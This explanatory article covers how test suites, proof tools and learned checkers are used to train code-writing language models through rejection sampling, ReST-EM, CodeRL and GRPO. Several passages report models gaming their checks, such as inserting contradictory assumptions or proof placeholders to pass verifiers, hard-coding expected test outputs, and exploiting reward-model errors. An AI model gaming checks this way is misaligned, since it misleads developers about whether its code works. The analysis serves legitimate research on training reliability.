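# How checked programs are used to train better code generators: expert iteration, distillation and reinforcement learning

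## The claim that a code checker can be turned into a better code writer

Large language models can write computer programs, and other software can check them. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof tool tries to prove that the program meets a written specification. A second language model can read the code and judge it. Programmers have long used tests to reject bad code, but AI developers also use all these kinds of checks to train the model that wrote the programs, either on the programs that passed or by rewarding it each time one passes. If this works as hoped, a developer with a decent checker can use it to train a model that writes better code even when nothing checks its output.

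The *generator* is the model that writes the programs and is trained. A *checker*, which many papers call a "verifier", is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a program.

### Sampling programs and checking them

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything written so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting called the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software nearly always draws the most likely token at a low temperature, and draws unlikely tokens more often at a high one. The same prompt can therefore produce different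 programs on different draws, which gives a checker programs to choose between.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured how much the samples differ. They introduced Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. For three problems shown in the paper, a single sample from the largest Codex model passes the tests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

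A unit test is one input with its expected result. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparing a program's text with a model answer, because two correct programs can look very different. In their data, wrong programs often resembled the model answer more closely than correct ones did. A check that runs the program, as unit tests do, is called an *execution check*. Its weakness is that it covers only the inputs somebody thought to include.

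A proof tool can cover every input, but it needs a formal specification to prove the code against. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes the chain from requirement to specification to code to verification, in which a mistake in the specification carries through to the later steps without the proof tool detecting it. The models in *AlgoVeri* (2026), which wrote code for the proof tools Dafny, Verus and Lean, got past verification in two ways. Some inserted a contradictory assumption, from which anything can be proved, or a placeholder that skips the proof. Others proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

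A *learned checker* is a model trained or prompted to judge code. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024), it needs neither tests nor a reference solution, and execution checks miss qualities like readability and security. But a learned checker only predicts whether code is good, so it can approve code that a single run would show to be faulty.

### Wrong programs that pass

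HumanEval's problem 58 calls for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, print ChatGPT's answer, which runs essentially like this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    both = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    both.sort()
    return list(set(both))
```

The third line sorts the list. The last line turns it back into a set, and a Python set does not keep its elements in order. On the original test inputs, such as [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the elements happen to stay in order and the program returns [2, 3]. When both inputs are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] in the standard Python interpreter. The program is wrong but passes the original tests, which makes it a *false positive*.

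A *false negative* is a correct program that the checker rejects. Liu and colleagues also found conditions that can cause false negatives. Many problem statements don't specify which inputs are legal or how to treat odd cases, so a program can follow one sensible reading and fail tests based on another. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions contained errors. When the researchers increased the number of tests about eightyfold, to an average of 764 per problem, the measured success rates of 26 models fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models that had ranked below ChatGPT moved above it.

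*J* combines both kinds of error into one number, the rate at which a checker accepts correct programs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose that 30% of a generator's programs are correct, and that the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a *J* of 0.75. Out of 1,000 programs, the checker accepts 285 correct ones and 140 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted programs are correct, compared with 30% before checking. A checker with a *J* of zero accepts correct and wrong programs at the same rate, so the share of correct programs stays at 30%.

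The 37-point rise in this example is the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much better the outputs become when a checker selects among the generator's samples. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it formally as the expected quality of the samples after the checker has reweighted them, minus their expected quality before, with no training in between. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that it is applied to recognising a fact, checking a computation and judging beauty, three abilities with different causes. In Song and colleagues' sense, the gap depends on both the generator and the checker.

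### Picking an output and changing the generator

The standard measure of a code generator is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of k-program batches that contain no correct program. In practice "correct" means "passed the tests", so weak tests inflate the figure. Drawing more samples helps a great deal on hard problems. If Codex solves a problem with probability 0.005 per sample, it has about a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100 samples.

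At run time, a checker can help select a correct program from many samples. Codex-S, a version of Codex that OpenAI fine-tuned further on correctly implemented functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. Drawing 100 samples and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model raised this to 44.5%. Choosing a sample that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. That last figure is a ceiling, since the same tests were used to select and grade the programs, and a programmer working in an editor usually has no tests. The model can write its own, but *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can fail: no sample is correct, the generated tests do not separate correct programs from incorrect ones, or the selection rule makes poor use of the differences the tests reveal.

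None of this changes the generator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that run-time methods train no parameters. Without the tests, Codex-S again solves 37.7% of problems, or 44.5% if the user generates 100 samples to choose from.

Training changes the model itself. Plain Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample, and the fine-tuning that produced Codex-S raised this to 37.7% without a checker at run time. OpenAI did that fine-tuning on functions that were already correct, whereas the methods covered here train on the generator's own programs and use a checker to judge them. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, developers sample many programs, keep those that pass and fine-tune the model on them. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), they update the model continually, using the result of the automatic check as the reward. For Codex-S, the questions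 are how much such training can close the gap between 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% with 100, and whether it can take the model beyond what it previously reached with 100 samples.

### Where the idea comes from

Training a fast model to imitate a slow, stronger process is older than code-writing language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced *expert iteration* for the board game Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite edges of a board. Their apprentice is a neural network that looks at a position and names a move at once. Their expert is a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before it settles on a move. One round has four steps:

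1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the researchers collect positions from the games.
2. The expert searches each position and records how it spread its simulations over the possible moves.
3. The researchers train a new apprentice to predict that spread.
4. The new apprentice steers the search towards promising moves, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

The gain comes from using the trained network to guide the next round of search. A network trained to imitate plain tree search played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When that network guided the search, the combination beat plain search in 97% of games, whereas plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later in training, apprentice networks playing without any search comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds. The final system won 75.3% of its games against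 MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, with both using 10,000 simulations per move.

According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning is limited by how far the expert outplays the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. Song and colleagues later gave a similar formula, in which the improvement from one round of training is at least the generation-verification gap minus whatever the model loses in imitating the selected outputs.

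DeepMind arrived at the same loop independently with AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised it as AlphaZero. One network proposes moves and predicts the result of the game. Training pushes its proposals towards the search's move probabilities and its predictions towards the actual outcome, which the rules score as a win, draw or loss. AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and later played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish without losing any.

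For language models, Singh and colleagues kept the loop but replaced the tree search with plain sampling and a pass-or-fail filter, so the "expert" is the generator plus its checker. This expert is weaker than the name suggests, because sampling does not look ahead. Code generation also lacks two advantages of board games. The rules of chess always identify the winner correctly, but tests sometimes give the wrong result for a program. A game between two random players also still has a winner, so learning can begin without any prior skill, whereas a generator that never writes a passing program leaves the checker with nothing to select. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, credits pre-training on large amounts of mathematics and code with supplying the plausible candidates that reinforcement learning then picks out.

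In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano (2017) proposed the same loop as a model for building safe AI, alternating two steps. *Amplification* calls a model many times to reach a better judgement than one call gives. *Distillation* trains the model to produce that judgement in a single call. More generally, distillation means training on the outputs of any stronger process, whether a larger model or the same model with a checker. Christiano worried that nobody knows how to write a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about. A model that improves by thinking longer might not need one.

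*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person splits a question into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, and the model trains on the combined answer, which is the distillation step. The paper calls this very similar to expert iteration, but without an external reward. The model learned five small algorithmic tasks almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. However, a hard-coded procedure stood in for the person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems this way. Training on checked programs keeps the distillation step and adds an external signal of success from the checker.

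### The claim and its four parts

Some writers make bold versions of the claim. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that a neural network can learn to do a task extremely well if it can make many fresh attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the success of code generation to a division of labour in which the model searches for candidates and a compiler, type checker or test suite confirms them.

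These claims rest more on argument than on tests. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular, so there are few results on them for comparison. Wei's conditions also include low noise, so the "law" doesn't cover every usable checker.

A testable version of the claim is that training a generator on a checker's verdicts produces a model that writes correct programs more often, on problems it did not train on and with no checker at run time. This version assumes that the generator already writes some correct programs and that the checker has a J above zero. A result can support one part of the claim and leave the rest open, so it helps to take the parts separately.

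1. The checker causes the gain. Training on sampled programs also changes the format and length of a model's answers, and Song and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can score higher merely by matching the format that a benchmark expects. A fair comparison trains on equally many programs that the checker did not select.
2. The gain goes beyond what the model could already do. Training that lifts the single-sample score towards the old pass@100 has made rare successes common. That is worth having, but it differs from solving problems that the old model would have missed in any realistic number of tries. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after training helps to tell the two apart.
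3. An imperfect checker suffices. J counts errors without regard to their kind, and the kind may matter more than the count. The set-ordering slip in problem 58 looks like an accident. A contradictory assumption that gets any program past a proof tool is an *exploitable error*, a false positive that the generator can learn to produce on purpose, and training would reward it every time.
4. Learned checkers work as execution checks do. Plenty of software has no thorough test suite, so a claim about code in general needs judging models to serve as well. Their mistakes may follow patterns that a generator can pick up, with no run of the program to contradict a plausible wrong answer. The same doubt applies to code reviewers built to help people oversee AI, if developers also train generators against them.

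## How checked programs are fed back into training

Training methods differ in what they do with programs that fail the check. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards them, while reinforcement learning can also train the model to make them less likely. Some methods restart from the original model in every round, and others continue training the model from the previous round. Researchers developed several of these methods on mathematics problems, where the check compares a final answer with an answer key. For code, the algorithm is the same except that the check runs tests on the program.

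### Keeping the programs that pass

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that each token of an example solution becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes the examples. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in five steps:

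1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on human-written solutions.
2. Let this fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to every training problem, at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Discard each solution that has a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation along the way.
4. Among the remaining solutions to a problem, keep one for each distinct list of equations.
5. Add these to the human-written solutions and fine-tune the pre-trained model on the combined set.

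The model that gets updated in step 5 is the pre-trained one from step 1, not the one that wrote the samples.

Step 4 removes most of the correct solutions as duplicates. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters wrote an average of 53.3 correct solutions out of 100 per problem, but only 5.25 of them used different equations. The 33-billion-parameter model wrote 88.7 correct solutions, but only 2.78 were distinct. It gained nothing from the extra training, which Yuan and colleagues put down to this lack of variety. Training on the duplicates as well took much longer and gave similar accuracy. With code, a developer has to decide what counts as a duplicate, since two programs can differ only in their variable names.

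Researchers use the name "rejection sampling" for more than one procedure. Yuan and colleagues collect samples once and train a fresh copy of the model. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) apply the name to RAFT, an algorithm that alternates between sampling and training. For each batch of problems, the current model writes several responses per problem, the developer keeps those with the highest reward, and the model trains on them before it writes the next batch. If the reward comes from a pass-or-fail check, the developer keeps the responses that pass.

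Both versions train only on successful attempts, so the model gets no direct information about the mistakes in failed ones. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined these failures in a 7-billion-parameter maths model from the Qwen family. The model solved many problems in some attempts but not in others, and its wrong answers were more varied on harder problems.

### Retrying with the answer shown

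Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, looked for a way to learn from problems that the generator fails to solve. Their "Self-Taught Reasoner" needs questions with known answers and about ten worked examples, which go into the prompt to show the model how to reason in writing. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current model writes one piece of reasoning and one answer per question. It always picks the most likely next token, which is called greedy decoding.
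2. For each question it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.
3. The researchers keep all reasoning, from either attempt, that ends in the correct answer. They delete the hint from the retries, so these look as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original pre-trained model on this set, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

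The rounds continue until performance stops improving. Greedy decoding produces only one attempt per question, so a question can count as a failure in step 1 even if the model would get it right in one sample out of five.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on addition, commonsense questions and GSM8K, but not on code. Their base model, GPT-J, got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds it reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits. A version trained to give the answer without written working reached 76.3%.

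A model given the answer as a hint can write reasoning that reaches the answer without supporting it. Singh and colleagues tried these retries in preliminary experiments, got many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, and left the retries out of their method. The nearest equivalent in code is to put the tests in the prompt. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed the risk with MBPP, a set of short Python problems that each come with three visible tests. A model may occasionally write an if-statement that returns the expected outputs for exactly those inputs. Such a program passes the tests, so it would go into the training set with the good ones.

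### The derivation of ReST-EM

ReST-EM, a method from Singh and colleagues, repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning for a few rounds. For code, they trained on 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a benchmark collected from coding websites. In each round, the current model writes 64 programs per problem. The researchers discard the programs that fail the tests and fine-tune the base model on at most ten passing programs per problem. The fine-tuned model then writes the next round's samples.

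Their paper also explains why this should raise the pass rate. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator writes program y for problem x, and let r(x, y) be the reward. The derivation introduces a variable O, which equals 1 when an output is good, and makes its probability proportional to the reward. If the reward is simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the probability of O = 1 is the generator's pass rate on the problem:

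```
P(O=1 | x)  =  sum over all y of  p(y|x) · r(x,y)
```

The sum runs over every possible program, so nobody can compute it. Singh and colleagues therefore raise a lower bound on its logarithm. Let q be any other probability distribution over programs. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and it follows that

```
log P(O=1 | x)  ≥  E_q[ log r(x,y) ]  −  KL( q || p )
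```

E_q is the average over programs drawn from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are the same. The algorithm increases the right-hand side in two alternating steps, a standard statistical technique called expectation-maximisation (EM).

The *E-step* keeps the generator fixed and finds the best q. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so q must not give any probability to a failing program. Otherwise it should stay as close to the generator as it can. The solution is proportional to the reward times the current model's probability:

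```
q(y|x)  =  r(x,y) · p(y|x) / (pass rate on x)
```

If the pass rate is 25%, q assigns each passing program four times its previous probability and each failing program zero. The right-hand side of the bound then equals log 0.25, the log of the pass rate, so the bound is exact for this q.

The *M-step* keeps q fixed and moves the generator towards it, by maximising the average of log p(y|x) over programs drawn from q. Although nobody can write q out in full, anyone can sample from it by drawing programs from the old generator and rejecting those that fail. Singh and colleagues write the step as a reward-weighted likelihood:

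```
choose p_new to maximise   E_{y ~ p_old} [ r(x,y) · log p_new(y|x) ]
```

A 0/1 reward gives failing programs a weight of zero and passing programs a weight of one, so training is ordinary fine-tuning on the programs that passed.

Neither step can lower the bound, so in theory each round leaves the pass rate the same or higher. This guarantee applies only to passing the checker on the training problems, and it assumes that both steps are exact. A real run has 64 samples per problem and a network that can overfit. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the test score fell after it.

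Standard reinforcement learning maximises the pass rate itself, the average reward of programs drawn from the current generator. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, is

```
E_{y ~ p} [ r(x,y) · gradient of log p(y|x) ]
```

This is also the gradient of the M-step at the start of a round, when the new model and the old one are still identical, so the two methods begin by moving in the same direction. They diverge as training proceeds because ReST-EM keeps training on programs from the old model, while standard reinforcement learning samples new ones from the latest model. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to the same gradient that takes greedy samples and makes several updates on each batch. A fixed set of samples is easier to manage with a very large model because the developer can finish sampling before training starts.

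### Capping the easy problems and restarting from the base model

Without the limit of ten programs per problem, easy problems would dominate the data. Out of 64 samples, a problem with a 90% pass rate yields about 58 passing programs, and one with a 5% pass rate yields about three. With the cap, the numbers are ten and three. In the derivation, the q from the E-step includes a division by the pass rate, which gives each problem the same total weight. The M-step formula omits that division, so each problem counts in proportion to how often the generator already solves it. The cap partly restores the equal weighting.

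Restarting from the base model in each round limits how far the generator can drift, because errors and habits from an earlier round can reach the next model only through the sampled programs, not through the parameters. Zelikman and colleagues restart to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues do so to preserve performance on other tasks. They compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's model and found similar scores on APPS, but the restarted model did better on HumanEval, which it had not trained on. They also left human-written solutions out of the training set, whereas Yuan and colleagues included them.

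### CodeRL and the first rewards from unit tests

Using test results as a reward is older than the term RLVR. In CodeRL, Le and colleagues, at Salesforce, trained CodeT5, a code model with 770 million parameters, on the APPS problems. Each sampled program received one of four rewards:

| Result of running the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| It does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when the tests run | −0.6 |
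| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Rewards like these can make training unstable because the updates vary so much from one sample to the next. Le and colleagues reduced the variation by subtracting a *baseline*, the reward for the program that the same model writes under greedy decoding. If the greedy program does not compile (−1.0) and the sampled one runs but fails a test (−0.3), the difference is +0.7, so training makes the sampled program more likely even though it is wrong. They intended this effect because it lets a weak model learn from programs that are only better than its usual attempt. In their ablations, removing the baseline reduced performance the most.

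They also wanted to weight the tokens of a program differently, because one stray space can break a Python program, and a single reward for the whole program penalizes every other token equally. So they trained a second, smaller model, the *critic*, to predict which of the four results a program would get. During training, they multiplied the update for each token by the probability that the critic, at that point in the program, gave to the actual result.

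CodeRL learned from human-written solutions as well as from tests. The generator first trained on those solutions for up to ten passes through the data, and the later stage gave equal weight to imitating them and to the reward. The finished system solved 2.69% of APPS problems with one sample. GPT-J, which is nearly eight times as large and had trained only on the human solutions, solved 1.82%. The two models had different pre-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

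### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and GRPO

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler arrangement. A response earns 10 points if an automatic check finds it correct and nothing otherwise, with a deduction for drifting from the starting model. The training set had about 30,000 prompts that tested mathematics or following exact instructions, such as using a required format. It did not include code, and the paper cites other work on rewards from running programs.

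Tulu 3 used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO takes its baseline from a *value model*, which reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will earn. The difference between the actual and predicted rewards shows whether a response did better or worse than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists two drawbacks of the value model. It is typically about as large as the generator, so it takes up memory and computing time, and it is hard to train well because only the last token of a response receives a score.

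DeepSeekMath replaced the value model with a baseline that takes much less compute. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the generator writes a group of responses to the same problem, and the baseline is their average reward. The DeepSeekMath experiments still took their rewards from a learned model. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rewards from automatic rules, which ran competition programs on prepared test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen generators exploit the models' errors in large training runs.

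DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, shows how GRPO runs in practice:

1. The generator writes 16 responses to each question at a temperature of 1.
2. The checker scores them. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.
3. For each response, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
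4. The update makes every token of a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Each update covers 32 questions, or 512 responses.

The algorithm keeps updating the current model rather than restarting from the base model, and it limits how far the model changes in two ways. One is *clipping*, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops pushing that probability further once the change passes a set limit. Tulu 3 set this limit at 20% for its version of PPO. In the first reinforcement learning stage of the main DeepSeek-R1 model, a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping applied. DeepSeek reports that tighter limits cut off the learning signal for many tokens and that looser ones can make training unstable.

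The other way to limit drift, besides restarting, is to penalize the generator's KL divergence from a reference model, which discourages drift without preventing it. In the Tulu 3 experiments, a weaker penalty let the model move further from its starting point, and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell as it moved. DeepSeek used a very small penalty and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 updates, so the generator could still move far from its starting point.

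Even this training does not always sample from the latest model. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 updates, so the last update used responses from a model 15 updates old. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, so it drew new samples about 650 times, compared with two or three times for ReST-EM. DeepSeekMath also describes an in-between method, online rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only correct responses but takes them from the model as it trains. Later sections compare how well these methods work.

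### One problem with eight samples

Suppose the generator writes eight programs for one problem, and two pass. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps those two and trains on them with equal weight. Making them more likely makes other programs less likely, since probabilities must sum to one, but the training doesn't specifically target the six that failed.

GRPO uses all eight. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

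```
passing program:   (1 − 0.25) / 0.433  ≈  +1.73
failing program:   (0 − 0.25) / 0.433  ≈  −0.58
```

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formulas. If p is the group's pass rate, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure. The total advantage of the passes always equals that of the failures in size. With 2 passes and 6 failures, 2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58 ≈ 3.46. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation, a variant that appears in *SPPO* (2026), which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54.

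The numbers depend heavily on how many of the eight programs pass:

| Programs that pass | Programs kept by filtering | GRPO advantage of a pass | GRPO advantage of a failure | Relative size of the GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 8 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 8 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
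| 8 of 8 | 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. The last column is based on a result in Bay and Yearick (2026). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that, before clipping and the KL penalty, the GRPO update for a problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a direction, which points from the failing programs towards the passing ones. The standard deviation is largest when half the programs pass. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division in step 3, so the multiplier becomes the square of the standard deviation. This reduces the weight of hard problems. With one success in eight, the update is 44% as large as with an even split, compared with 66% under GRPO.

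When all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and GRPO provides no training signal from that problem. Filtering also provides none when all eight fail, but when all eight pass, it keeps them as training data. Training on them mostly reinforces what the generator can already do, which is another reason for a cap.

Mistakes by the checker also affect the methods differently. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, both methods reinforce it, and GRPO gives it the same +1.73 as the correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. If one of the six failing programs is correct, filtering loses a good example, but GRPO gives it −0.58 and makes the model less likely to generate it.

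### Groups in which every result is the same

Groups in which all samples pass or all fail are common. If each sample passes with probability p, this happens in a group of eight with probability p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. That is 10% for a problem with a pass rate of 25%, 66% at 5%, and 96% at 0.5%, the rate at which Codex solved the hardest of the three HumanEval examples mentioned earlier. Bay and Yearick calculate from published success rates on 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

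*DAPO* (2025) describes how this gets worse during training. As the generator improves, it solves more problems on every attempt, so fewer problems in each batch contribute to the update. DAPO uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups whose programs all pass or all fail and draws new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups, though this requires extra sampling.

But discarding doesn't help with the hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that if every problem has the same group size, all eight samples will nearly always fail on the hardest ones, so these drop out and training is limited to problems of medium difficulty. It therefore draws more samples for hard problems. At a pass rate of 5%, going from 8 samples to 64 cuts the chance that every sample fails from 66% to about 4%.

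### Training a different model on the checked programs

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a *student* model on passing programs written by a different model, the *teacher*. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines rejection fine-tuning this way and gives GPT-4 as an example of a teacher. The filter is the same as before, but a gain may now come from the teacher's greater ability rather than the checker.

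A strong teacher can supply solutions to problems that the student never solves. Singh and colleagues used solutions by PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to train the smaller PaLM 2-S on competition mathematics. This improved the student more than training on its own checked solutions did, probably because the teacher's solutions covered more of the problems. Smaller models can also serve as teachers. Yuan and colleagues pooled correct solutions from four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and removed the duplicates. This left 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 2.78 from a 33-billion-parameter model. Training on the pool improved the larger model, while training on its own samples had not.

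DeepSeek used nearly all of these methods in one project. The main DeepSeek-R1 model first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then by reinforcement learning, then by rejection sampling and fine-tuning, and finally by reinforcement learning again. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the fine-tuning stage used about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, and DeepSeek then trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the same 800,000 samples. DeepSeek distilled these smaller models by fine-tuning alone, so no checker scored their own attempts, and they could benefit from one only through another model's answers.

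## What theory says about when a checker must help

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ReST-EM and GRPO all shift probability from programs that the checker rejects to programs that it accepts. If we ignore clipping, caps and small samples, the effect of one round is easy to calculate. The result strongly supports the claim that a checker helps, but it depends on assumptions about the checker's errors and the range of programs the generator can produce, which may not hold in real training.

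### Multiplying the odds

Take a single problem, and let c be the share of the generator's programs that are correct. The checker accepts correct programs at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b, so J = a − b. Suppose that the generator writes an unlimited number of programs, the developer keeps those that pass, and the fine-tuned model imitates the kept set perfectly. The new share of correct programs is

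```
c_new  =  a·c / ( a·c + b·(1−c) )
```

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong programs:

```
c_new / (1−c_new)  =  (a/b) · c / (1−c)
```

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct program by a/b. Any checker with a J above zero has a/b above 1, so it improves the generator, and enough rounds bring the share of correct programs arbitrarily close to 100%. Even a checker that accepts 51% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones would raise that share from 20% to 80% in about 140 rounds.

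J determines the direction of the change but not its size. For example, a strict checker that accepts 30% of correct programs and no wrong ones has a J of 0.3, as does a lenient checker that accepts every correct program and 70% of wrong ones. If 20% of programs are correct at the start, one round of filtering raises that share to 100% with the strict checker and 26% with the lenient one. When samples are plentiful, false positives do more harm than false negatives because they put wrong programs in the training data, while false negatives only waste samples.

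The rise in one round also has a simple form:

```
c_new − c  =  c·(1−c)·J / (share of programs accepted)
```

For a pass-or-fail checker, this is the generation-verification gap. More generally, Song and colleagues state that the gap is positive if, on every problem, the weight the checker gives a program correlates positively with the program's quality. It matters that this holds on every problem, because a checker can have a positive J on average but a negative J on problems where its tests are based on a misreading of the task, and filtering makes the generator worse on those problems.

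Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty follows a weaker version of the same rule. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a perfect checker, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a correct program by e^β, where β grows as the penalty weakens. For an imperfect checker, the same calculation gives a factor of (a·e^β + 1 − a)/(b·e^β + 1 − b), which is above 1 whenever J is positive and approaches a/b as the penalty disappears.

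All of this describes each training problem separately. The odds formula does not cover how much of the gain carries over to new problems.

### When the checker repeats its mistakes

Suppose a generator is correct 20% of the time, and a checker accepts all correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates, J, is 0.9, and their ratio, a/b, is 10. The odds that a program is correct rise from 20:80 to 200:80 (71% correct) after one round, and to 2,000:80 (96%) after a second.

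The second step is valid only if the checker makes its errors at random, so that it again accepts 10% of whatever wrong programs the new generator writes. With a test suite, a wrong program that passes once normally passes every time. Of the 100 original programs, 20 are correct and 80 are wrong, and 8 of the wrong ones pass. The new generator imitates the 28 that pass, so 71% of its output is correct, as before. Every program it writes now passes, so another round of filtering changes nothing.

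| | Correct, random errors | J on current programs | Correct, same wrong programs always pass | J on current programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.9 |
| After round 1 | 71% | 0.9 | 71% | 0 |
| After round 2 | 96% | 0.9 | 71% | 0 |
| After round 3 | 99.6% | 0.9 | 71% | 0 |

Measuring the checker's error rates before training would give the same figures in both cases, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the generator's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Real training probably falls between the two cases, because a retrained network also writes programs it has never written before, and the tests will catch some of the new mistakes.

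### Programs that never turn up

As in the E-step of ReST-EM, filtering only rescales existing probabilities, so a program with a probability of zero stays at zero, however good the checker is. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every token some probability, so no program that fits its length limit has a probability of exactly zero. The practical constraint is how many samples the developer can generate.

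If a sample is correct with probability s, the chance of at least one correct program in n samples is 1 − (1−s)^n. With s = 0.001 and n = 64, the number of samples per problem in ReST-EM, this chance is about 6%. Raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 samples. Such problems still have some use in a large training set, since 64 samples on each of 1,000 such problems would yield a correct program for about 62 of them.

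False positives are a bigger worry on hard problems. Suppose the checker accepts every correct program and only 1% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.99. If one program in a thousand is correct, the accepted set contains about ten wrong programs for each correct one. A test suite that is good enough for easy problems can therefore produce mostly bad training data on hard ones.

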